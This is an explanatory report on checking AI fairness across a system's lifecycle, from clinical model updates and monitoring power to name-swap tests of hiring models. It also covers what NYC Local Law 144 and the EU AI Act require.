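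Retraining on all earlier data raised the AUROC from about 0.6 to 0.65. It also reduced the gap in true positive rates between children whose caregivers had more and less education, from 25 points to 17. But the gap in AUROC between the same groups grew from 0.07 to 0.10. The table in Bilionis and colleagues' paper shows that retraining on only the latest period produced larger gaps in true positive rates by age, education and income than retraining on all the data did, but a smaller gap by sex. This only partly supports their statement that using only the latest period consistently made disparities worse.

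An update can also harm a group that nobody thought to compare. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied 78,475 emergency visits at one hospital. Three hours after each patient arrived, their model predicted whether the hospital would admit them, and the 20% with the highest scores went on an alert list. They compared ordinary retraining with an update that added laboratory results, which about a sixth of patients did not yet have.

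The update placed 38.4% of all admitted patients on the list, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, the share fell from 18.8% to 4.2%. The model had learned that untested patients are usually less ill, so it ranked them below others on a list of fixed length. Calibration for untested patients improved, so someone monitoring only calibration would have missed the problem.

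This affects fairness between racial groups because hospitals test some patients faster than others. At a second hospital, 62% of Black patients and 69% of White patients had results within three hours. The share of admitted, untested Black patients on the list at that hospital fell from 14.9% to 1.6%.

The researchers largely solved the problem by reserving the same share of the list for untested patients as they had held before the update. At the first hospital, this brought the figure for untested patients back to 18.7%, while the overall figure fell only from 38.4% to 38.1%. Untested Black patients there still did slightly worse than after ordinary retraining (11.7% against 14.2%), because the reserved places did not go to every group in the same proportions.

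A change that engineers might not consider an update can alter a fairness verdict. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran a language model with 24 billion parameters in a format that stores numbers less precisely. On a task of classifying people's employment status, the model selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap in selection between the sexes fell from 5.7 points to 4.2, so the model passed a 5-point limit it had previously failed. The change in the gap was within sampling error, and the model failed again when the researchers made it select as many people as before, so the less precise format isn't fairer. But anyone reporting a fairness result should state the format as well as the model. Smaller changes to the arithmetic altered some decisions close to the threshold but almost never a verdict.

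To find out whether an update reduced a gap, an auditor can run the old and new models on the same people. The comparison is difficult because chance makes gaps look larger. If the true positive rate is 50% in both groups and the auditor checks 500 people with the outcome in one group and 2,000 in the other, the measured gap will average 2 points in size, in either direction. An old model with no gap will therefore appear to have one, and the new model can appear to reduce it.

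Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated 2,000 such audits, each covering ten periods with 1,250 people per period. With a common method of calculating the uncertainty interval, 78 audits reached a correct conclusion, 3 reached a wrong one and 1,919 were inconclusive. With another common method, applied to the same data and giving intervals of the same width, 376 were correct and 43 were wrong, including 13 that wrongly found a reduction. About one in ten of the second method's firm conclusions was therefore wrong. Auditors should choose the method beforehand and accept that the result will often be inconclusive.

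Auditors could in principle approve a range of future updates in advance. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes an audit in which the owner states what kinds of model it might adopt, and the auditor identifies which of those models have the same statistical parity gap as the current one. The owner would then not need a new audit for each approved update. But the approval covers only the measure and the population that the auditor examined, so it would not have protected the untested patients.

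### Decisions that shape later data

A system can also cause its own drift, because its decisions affect the records that developers later use to retrain and test it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) analyses software that sends patrols to places where it expects crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. If a patrol goes each day to the neighbourhood with more records and finds one incident there, after 100 days the records will show 111 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. A test against those records would make the software appear to predict crime well. Ensign and Friedler found that crimes reported by residents weaken this loop but can't remove it unless developers also change the model's inputs.

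The loop can also run the other way, when a system works. Treatment that prevents illness makes correct warnings look like false alarms, and retraining can then remove those warnings. Suppose one group of patients has a 10% risk, the model flags anyone whose risk is above 8%, and treatment halves the group's risk once its patients are flagged. The new records show a rate of 5%, so the retrained model stops flagging these patients, they no longer get the treatment, and their risk returns to 10%. If a second group has the same risk but can't get the treatment, its recorded rate stays at 10%, so the retrained model keeps flagging its patients even though they don't benefit from the warnings.

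Simulations suggest that starting with a fair system does little to keep it fair. In one from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a recommendation system began without bias, but its recommendations made people more or less likely to click. After about 10,000 rounds of use and retraining, the model overestimated one group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimated the other's by the same amount. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, cites two studies in which this effect made models trained to be fair become unfair after deployment.

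As with missing labels, the remedy is to collect some outcomes that don't depend on the system's decisions, for example from patrols on randomly chosen routes. Without such data, more monitoring repeats the same error and makes people more confident in the result.

### How slowly monitoring finds a gap

Suppose a model finds 80% of deaths among men but its true positive rate among women has fallen to 75%. The number of deaths an evaluator needs in each group to detect that difference is approximately

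n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. If 1% of patients die, each group needs about 110,000 operations to reach 1,100 deaths.

Between 2014 and 2023, the veterans' hospitals performed 145,559 eligible operations on women. At that pace, 110,000 would take almost seven and a half years. The calculation behind the 110,000 assumes groups of equal size, but these hospitals operated on almost ten times as many men as women. With that many men for comparison, about 640 deaths among women would be enough.

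| Outcome | Overall rate | Operations on women needed, equal groups | Operations on women needed, ten times as many men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.0% | 110,000 (7.4 years) | 64,000 (4.3 years) |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 48,000 (3.2 years) | 28,000 (1.9 years) |
| Readmission | 8.5% | 13,000 (10 months) | 7,500 (6 months) |

The real times would be longer, because women had lower rates of all three outcomes than the overall figures used here. To show that the gap had grown since an earlier test, not just that it exists now, an evaluator would need data on about 2,100 deaths in each group in both periods, because the earlier figure is uncertain too.

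Even one of the largest hospital systems in the United States could therefore go years without noticing a 5-point gap in detecting deaths. In a single quarter it would record about 37 deaths among women, so chance could move the measured true positive rate by 13 points either way. The 2013 test was no more precise, with an interval for the gap between women and men that ran from −22.5 to +21.5 points. Davis and colleagues highlight drift in accuracy, specificity (the share of patients without a complication whom the model leaves unflagged) and calibration, which are all measured on far more patients.

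Checking more often doesn't solve this, because a quarterly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about two false alarms in ten years even if the gap never changed. Some monitors instead add up how far the gap exceeds a limit at each check, and raise an alarm when the total becomes large. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested this method on 21 combinations of model and data. Nine already exceeded the limit of 0.1 and triggered an alarm almost immediately. Five triggered an alarm only after seven or eight steps of simulated deterioration, and seven never did, including one whose gap rose from 0.01 to nearly 0.13. The alarm also needs local tuning. In *KAISEN*'s simulations, a setting chosen for one set of patients did not work reliably for another.

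An evaluator can look for larger gaps, since detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires only about 290 deaths per group. Hospitals can also pool their counts. In the meantime, measures that need no outcome labels can give an early warning. For very small groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating the question as unresolved and examining the decision procedure, including the inputs it uses and documented practice. In its simulations, a planted gap of 15 points was detected in about 95% of runs with 120 people in the subgroup, but in only 9% with five.

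### What should reopen a claim

Monitoring is slow to reveal problems, so an organisation should also recheck a fairness claim when a change could make the old result wrong. An error rate depends on the model, the threshold, the people the model is used on, and how outcomes are recorded, so a change in any of these is a reason to check.

Updates include recalibration, new inputs and new numerical formats. The organisation can run the old and new versions on stored cases before switching. It should compare results for patients with and without any new input, as well as for the usual groups.

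A fairness result may not hold at a new site. Siddappa and colleagues found that 83% of patients had laboratory results within three hours at one hospital and 67% at the other. An update that pushes untested patients down the list would therefore affect about twice as large a share of patients at the second hospital. Staff can check local records for this difference before launch.

If the threshold changes, the hospital can recalculate the error rates from stored scores and outcomes. Recalibration has the same effect as a new threshold, because it moves some patients' scores across the old one. In the veterans' study, updating the readmission model reduced its true positive rate to below its initial level.

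*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center used to predict suicidal behaviour. In its first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to many more kinds of patients, and the number rose to 136. It stayed at about 22 among the original patients, so the model had not deteriorated, but any claim about how reliable its flags were needed a new test because the population had changed.

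Checks at a set interval catch changes that have no event attached, such as the gradual trends in the veterans' hospitals. The length of the interval should depend on how fast outcomes accumulate. For readmissions among women in that system, a yearly check could find a 5-point gap, but for deaths it would mostly measure chance, and the report should state the smallest gap that the data could have revealed.

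Retraining a model more often is no substitute for rechecking its fairness. In a six-year simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found an AUROC of 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. These figures measure overall performance, but each additional update may also invalidate an earlier fairness result.

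### Who monitors, and who may stop the system?

Davis, Walsh and Matheny argue that hospitals have a right and a duty to monitor the models they use, whoever built them. Acting on the results is harder, because a licence may forbid a hospital from recalibrating or retraining a commercial model, and the supplier may not have documented the training well enough for anyone else to try.

Few hospitals could find a gap in rare outcomes on their own. A hospital that performs 1,000 operations a year on women, with a death rate of 1%, would need 110 years to record 1,100 deaths. A supplier or a national body can combine counts from many hospitals, but a combined figure can hide a problem at one of them, and a supplier has a commercial interest in the result. It makes sense for an organisation independent of the supplier to pool the counts, and for each hospital to watch for local changes and listen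 to its clinicians, who may notice that a tool is failing before the problem shows up in the statistics.

The hospital should have the power to suspend the system, because it is responsible for the patients and can act the same day. A licence can prevent a hospital from changing a model but still let it switch the model off, and the hospital can insist on this before signing. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends warning and stop thresholds, a named person who approves each update, and a plan for returning to the previous version. *AEGIS*, a system for managing changes to medical AI, applies such rules to a model that predicts sepsis. It rejects any update that finds less than 65% of cases in a fixed test set and sends borderline updates to clinicians for review. A fairness rule would need a similar minimum for each group, because an update could meet the overall minimum while missing too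 many cases among women.

Hospitals have little guidance on how large a fairness gap should be before they pause a tool. Requiring statistical certainty is too strict when reaching it can take years. A hospital could instead restrict the tool's use or add human checks when a gap seems likely, and suspend the tool when it is likely to do more harm than working without it. That comparison requires figures for working without the tool, which Amsterdam lacked for the months of its pilot.

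## What can be claimed about a general-purpose model before its use is known?

The developers of the hypertension tool knew from the start whom it would assess and what its warnings were for, but a company that trains a large language model knows neither. The model learns from an enormous collection of writing to produce text, and people can use the same model to write a bedtime story, correct an email or screen job applications. The company that trains it (the developer) often sells access to other companies (adapters), which build products on it. An employer or hospital (the deployer) then uses one of those products on people the developer knows nothing about.

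The developer of a general-purpose model trains and tests it before an adapter decides what problem to solve with it. Most fairness measures need a defined group of affected people and a decision about them, and the developer has neither when it runs its fairness tests. It can still check whether the model's answers change when a tester changes a name in a fixed set of requests, but it can't check whether women and men will get interviews at equal rates, because there are no applicants or interview decisions to measure yet.

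### Measures that need a decision

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that statistical parity applies only to classification decisions. The other measures for classifiers have similar problems with free text.

| Measure | What it compares | Problem with free text |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Shares of positive decisions | A story contains no decision. A tester can count something else, such as female heroes, but has to choose what to count and what share would be fair |
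| Equalised odds, predictive parity | Decisions and recorded outcomes | Both work for questions with a known answer, but a cover letter has no outcome label |
| Calibration within groups | Risk scores and recorded outcomes | There is no risk score. The probability of the next word is not the probability of an event in someone's life |
| Counterfactual fairness | One person's result in two possible worlds | A tester can change a name, but would need a causal model to know what else should change |

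Changing a name is the most practical of these tests because it works on any request, but it leaves the person's school and way of writing unchanged, so it is narrower than counterfactual fairness. It can refute a claim that names make no difference, but it can't establish that the model serves two groups equally well when they write in their own words.

### The argument that no general-purpose model can be fair

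Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses. Part of their argument is that protected attributes are hard to remove from text. A lender can delete the gender column from a table, but ordinary writing is full of such information, and removing it can destroy the meaning. In one of their examples, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, the sentence no longer explains why the trip was easy. Language models can also guess a person's age, location and gender from what that person writes online.

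Different uses also require different treatment of the same attribute. A lender may have to ignore gender, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing gender from the model's internal representations could help in lending and do harm in medicine. A general-purpose model also has no single population on which to measure its error rates. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population to which someone might apply it.

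Their last argument is that a system made of fair parts can still be unfair. Suppose an employer uses one model to summarise résumés and another to rank the summaries. The first shortens everyone's résumé equally and leaves out the reasons for career breaks. The second gives equal scores to equal summaries and marks down unexplained breaks. Each could pass its own fairness test, but together they would disadvantage women if women had taken more breaks than men to care for children.

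The paper's title is stronger than its argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems. Their reasons count against a developer's guarantee that a model is fair in every use, but don't imply that it must be unfair in any particular one. If an employer asks a model for a yes or no on each job application, the model is acting as a classifier, and testers can again compare shares and error rates. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in specific contexts and ask developers to share information about how people actually use them.

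*Biased Tales*, by Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, took this approach to children's stories written by language models. The stories contained 55% more appearance-related attributes when the main character was a girl than when it was a boy. A publisher of children's books could act on that finding, but an employer would learn little from it about hiring.

### Do benchmarks predict bias in realistic tasks?

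Developers often support fairness claims with benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one kind of benchmark predicts what models do in more realistic tasks. The benchmark gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of male and female next words. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories, fictional profiles of product users, and short texts for learners of English. All four tests used the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

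The researchers calculated three scores for each test. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women, skew is the overall tilt towards men, and stereotype is how closely the text follows the majority sex in each occupation. The choice of score matters because a model that always makes nurses women and mechanics men would have the worst possible neutrality and stereotype scores, but a skew of zero.

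The table gives the rank correlations between the benchmark and each realistic task. A value of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

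The average correlation is 0.12. Results on one realistic task hardly predicted results on another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A buyer who used the benchmark to choose the least biased of three Llama 2 models would have been right in three of nine comparisons, as often as by guessing.

However, only seven models had benchmark results, and with seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so it provides no evidence that the benchmark predicts bias in use but doesn't prove that it can't. The lack of evidence is still a problem for a developer who cites the benchmark, because the developer has to support the claim.

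*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies found weak relationships partly because they measured bias differently before and after adapting a model. The paper used one measure throughout: how much more often a model chose an occupation when a sentence contained "he" rather than "she". On this measure, the correlation between a model's raw word probabilities and its answers to written instructions was at least 0.94.

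This contradicts Lum and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within each model, so their result means that a model that links nursing with women still does so when it receives instructions, not that a benchmark ranks different models correctly. The size of the bias also changed with instructions. In the larger Llama 3 model, the average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

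*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) compared artificial sentences with existing collections of real text on the same tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a news report. For one Llama 3 model, bias measured on the two kinds of text correlated at 0.88 to 0.98, so artificial test sentences may not be the main problem. The study covered bias towards politicians, parties, companies and news sources, so the result may not hold for protected groups. Together, the three studies suggest that a result is more likely to carry over if the test gives the model the same job as the product will.

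Results for newer models also depend on the task. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models seven kinds of task and counted how often their answers matched a stereotype, with 0.5 meaning no preference. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose which group should receive authority or resources, it refused 23% of the time, but all the answers it gave were stereotyped, a score of 1.00. When it completed sentences, it scored 0.57. These two scores support the claim that the task matters. They don't support the paper's conclusion that models resist stereotypes in obvious tests and reproduce them in subtle ones, because the answers were more stereotyped in the more obvious test.

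### A developer's test on real requests

The developer of a popular chatbot can test it on real user requests. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI classified 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to January 2024 into 66 tasks. They gave the first message of a chat to the model again with different user names, then asked another model, GPT-4o, whether any difference between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

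Chatbots can answer the same request differently each time, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. Suppose a chatbot suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. By chance, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the opposite will happen in another quarter. Subtracting one rate from the other correctly gives a net rate of zero.

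The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on a random sample of requests for all six models. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote stories. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but other developers could use the method.

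The results are more reliable for gender than for race. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings, but the correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. The test also used only the first message and missed differences in how groups write. Most importantly for an employer, the test measured fairness to the person using the chatbot. A model may give recruiters equally good answers whatever their names are and still treat the applicants unequally.

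### Tests of models that screen job applications

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models' fairness to applicants, using 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans, and the model had to decide whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

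Names can change many results even when the gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The published gap of 3 points implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name, so most of them cancelled out. A developer that reports only the gap leaves out how often a name changed someone's result.

The wording around an application can also change the gap. When Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to accept only the best candidates, they found gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, although instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests. Changing the models' internal calculations kept the gaps below 2.5%, but an adapter that only rents access to a model usually can't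 do that. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of a gender gap may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered wording in job adverts, based on hiring in Japan.

The form of answer requested from a model also affects its judgements. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, using six ways of asking for a judgement. They found little or no bias from names. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When a model compared two résumés, their order affected its choice. A tool that always listed applicants alphabetically could therefore disadvantage groups whose surnames tend to come early or late in the alphabet. Roy and colleagues therefore assess the complete system, including its instructions and settings, rather than the model alone.

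The employer's cut-off can change the result even if the tool stays the same. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 50 for one group of applicants and 49 for another.

| First group above the cut-off | Second group above the cut-off | Second group's rate relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 92% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 84% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 78% |

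American employment guidelines treat it as a warning sign when one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's. A one-point difference is well within that limit if the groups pass at rates of 50% and 49%, but not if they pass at 2% and 1%. The developer can't know in advance what the pass rates will be for the employers who use its model.

### Who can support which claim?

Suppose a hospital group uses a screening tool that one company built on a language model rented from another. Each of the three organisations can support different claims.

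| Organisation | A claim it can support | Evidence | Information it must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | In a stated hiring test, changing the name altered at most a stated share of this version's answers | Paired applications, with results for each group | To the toolmaker: model version, test date, requests used, groups and languages covered, known failures, and notice of changes |
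| Builder of the screening tool | With these settings, equally qualified test applicants get similar scores whatever their names or order | Tests of the complete tool on realistic résumés and adverts | To the employer: settings, jobs tested, results at several cut-offs, and each applicant's score. To the developer: failures that come from the model |
| Employer | Applicants from each group reach interview at similar rates, and recruiters treat equal scores alike | Applicants' groups, scores and recruiters' decisions | To the toolmaker: adverts, cut-off, mix of applicants, results by group, and complaints |

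The toolmaker can do much of its testing before it has a customer. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), for example, compared several language models with a working hiring model on real résumés. But the toolmaker has to repeat its tests when the developer changes the model, so it needs notice of changes.

Only the employer can find out whether the tool rejects suitable applicants from one group more often, for instance by interviewing a random sample of those it would normally turn away. No one can check the claim about interview rates unless the employer also records applicants' groups.

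Claims about teams should be divided in the same way. For example, the diversity of the developer's team is no evidence about who chose the tool's instructions or the hospital's cut-off.

If the hospital finds that fewer women than men reach interview, the three organisations need one another's information to find out why. The scores show whether the gap appears before or after recruiters decide. If it appears before, the toolmaker can run the same applications with the names changed. If privacy rules prevent the hospital from sharing the applications, it can run the toolmaker's test itself and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists. If changing the names closes the gap, the toolmaker can try other instructions or ask the developer to correct the model. If the gap remains, the organisations can next examine other details in the résumés, such as career breaks, and differences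 in who applied.

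## What do laws and standards require to be shown, and when?

Most laws on AI require a particular organisation to produce a document or figure by a set deadline, such as before a tool's first use or every year afterwards. They don't require anyone to prove that the system is fair. The deadline may fall before the relevant evidence exists, and the figure may support a narrower claim than readers expect.

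New York City's Local Law 144 has governed automated tools for hiring and promotion since July 2023. The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of system, but in July 2026 legislators postponed its main duties for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools. Standards bodies and regulators have also published voluntary documents, some of which follow the stages of development and use more closely than either law does.

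### Planning and the team

The AI Act mentions diverse development teams but doesn't require them. Article 95 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists "inclusive and diverse development teams" among the possible aims of voluntary codes of conduct, and the 2026 amendments didn't change this part. The Act's recitals are explanatory passages that come before its articles. One of them (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) also encourages "diversity of the development teams, including gender balance", as a measure that companies apply "on a voluntary basis". The Act therefore sets no definition that a supplier must meet to advertise its team as diverse, and it doesn't prohibit uniform teams.

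The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is more specific but also voluntary. It recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk throughout the lifecycle and that organisations document who took part. Its examples of diversity include disciplines and expertise as well as demographics, so men of the same age and background could claim to be a diverse team because they have different professions. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so anyone who relies on this wording should name the version.

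IEEE 7003-2024, an engineering standard on algorithmic bias, centres on a "bias profile", a record that a team starts early and maintains throughout the system's life. The profile covers the people affected, the data, the risks and later changes. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has a similar annex on fairness in its guidance on AI and data protection. The annex covers the stages from problem formulation to decommissioning and warns about poorly chosen targets and proxies. It explains how to meet a binding duty to process personal data fairly, but is not law. The regulator put the guidance under review after Parliament changed data protection law in 2025.

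### Data and the search for bias

In the EU, the duties on high-risk systems first affect developers when they choose their data. The European Commission's *Article 10* summarises the requirement as using high-quality data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, developers must address how they label and clean the data, what they assume the data measure, and whether the data contain biases that could harm people. If this duty had applied to the health-cost algorithm described earlier, its developers would have had to state that they were using cost as a measure of need, and a reviewer could have objected before training.

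Article 10 doesn't choose a fairness measure or set a maximum gap between groups, so an inspector can ask how well a developer examined the data but can't reject a model for exceeding a legal limit. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification from 2024, gives more practical guidance on reducing unwanted bias at different stages of developing models that classify cases or predict quantities. A developer can use it to justify a method, but still has to test whether the method worked.

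Looking for bias often requires data that privacy law treats as especially sensitive, such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose, under strict conditions. (A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name.) *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use of such data be necessary, but legislators kept the "strict necessity" test.

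An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect people's privacy but can make later fairness checks harder. A developer that deletes its records of patients' ethnicity after correcting a model can't recalculate the gap between ethnic groups for the same patients a year later.

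The extended permission already applies, so organisations can use it to prepare for duties that start later, but it doesn't require them to look for bias.

### Before first use in the EU

Before first using a high-risk system, some organisations must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. These organisations include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A private employer that only screens its own applicants generally doesn't have to do this, although recruitment tools count as high-risk.

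The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. The organisation has no results from its own use of the system when it does the assessment, so the assessment is a forecast and a plan. The Omnibus allows the organisation to reuse parts of its data protection assessment, and the Commission's AI Office must develop a questionnaire template. Both save work, but they also make it easier to complete the assessment without learning anything new about the system.

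The Omnibus also expanded the rules on passing information along the supply chain. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, disclose known failures and give the company access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may make such a change to its system. A toolmaker that rents a model should therefore check the supplier's terms before promising an employer any evidence about bias.

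### The New York audit before use

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out, but the city's rule doesn't require employers to offer another selection process.

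The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. These figures come from the city's own example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
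|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White applicants | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The last ratio is just below 0.8, the usual warning threshold. If the tool had selected one more of those 17 women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

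An impact ratio compares the same shares as statistical parity, so an auditor can calculate it early, without outcome labels. But it can't show whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are suitable for a job, and the tool selects 40 people of each sex. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if all 40 selected men are suitable and only 20 of the selected women are, the tool has selected 80% of the suitable men and 40% of the suitable women.

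For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers set their cut-off at the median, and a ratio that looks acceptable there can fall below 0.8 at a stricter cut-off, as the bell-curve example in the previous section showed. A technical paper also titled *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that neither this measure nor an earlier proposal to compare average scores can reliably detect bias, because both miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

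### Which data, and which decision?

The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on other employers' records or on test data. Later, it can rely on an audit that pools several employers' records only if it gives the auditor its own. Test data are allowed only while there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule doesn't define. In the city's examples, an agency's six months of records are too few, and an employer with enough data from three years of use can no longer rely on test data.

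This follows the order in which evidence becomes available, but pooling employers' records can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.50. The auditor combines these records with those of other employers, whose tools selected 2,450 of 4,900 men and 2,450 of 4,900 women. The employer can then publish the combined ratio of 0.99.

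*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor must examine the tool alone, the entire decision process, or part of it. The audit of Barcelona's employment agency found disparities at particular stages despite overall parity, so this choice could determine whether an audit finds a problem.

### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight may not be covered, and outsiders can't see what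 weights an employer uses.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits from 44 reports published between July 2023 and November 2024. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Some of the test data was uninformative about the tool, such as the randomly generated scores used in one audit and, in another, data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

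In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios collected for the student investigators' study were above 0.8. Both can be true because each audit contains many ratios. The city's example has 23, three of which are always 1.00. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. This is a reason to check the size of each group before treating a low ratio as a sign of bias.

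Missing data are a more serious problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the city's example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for most of the people assessed.

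### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

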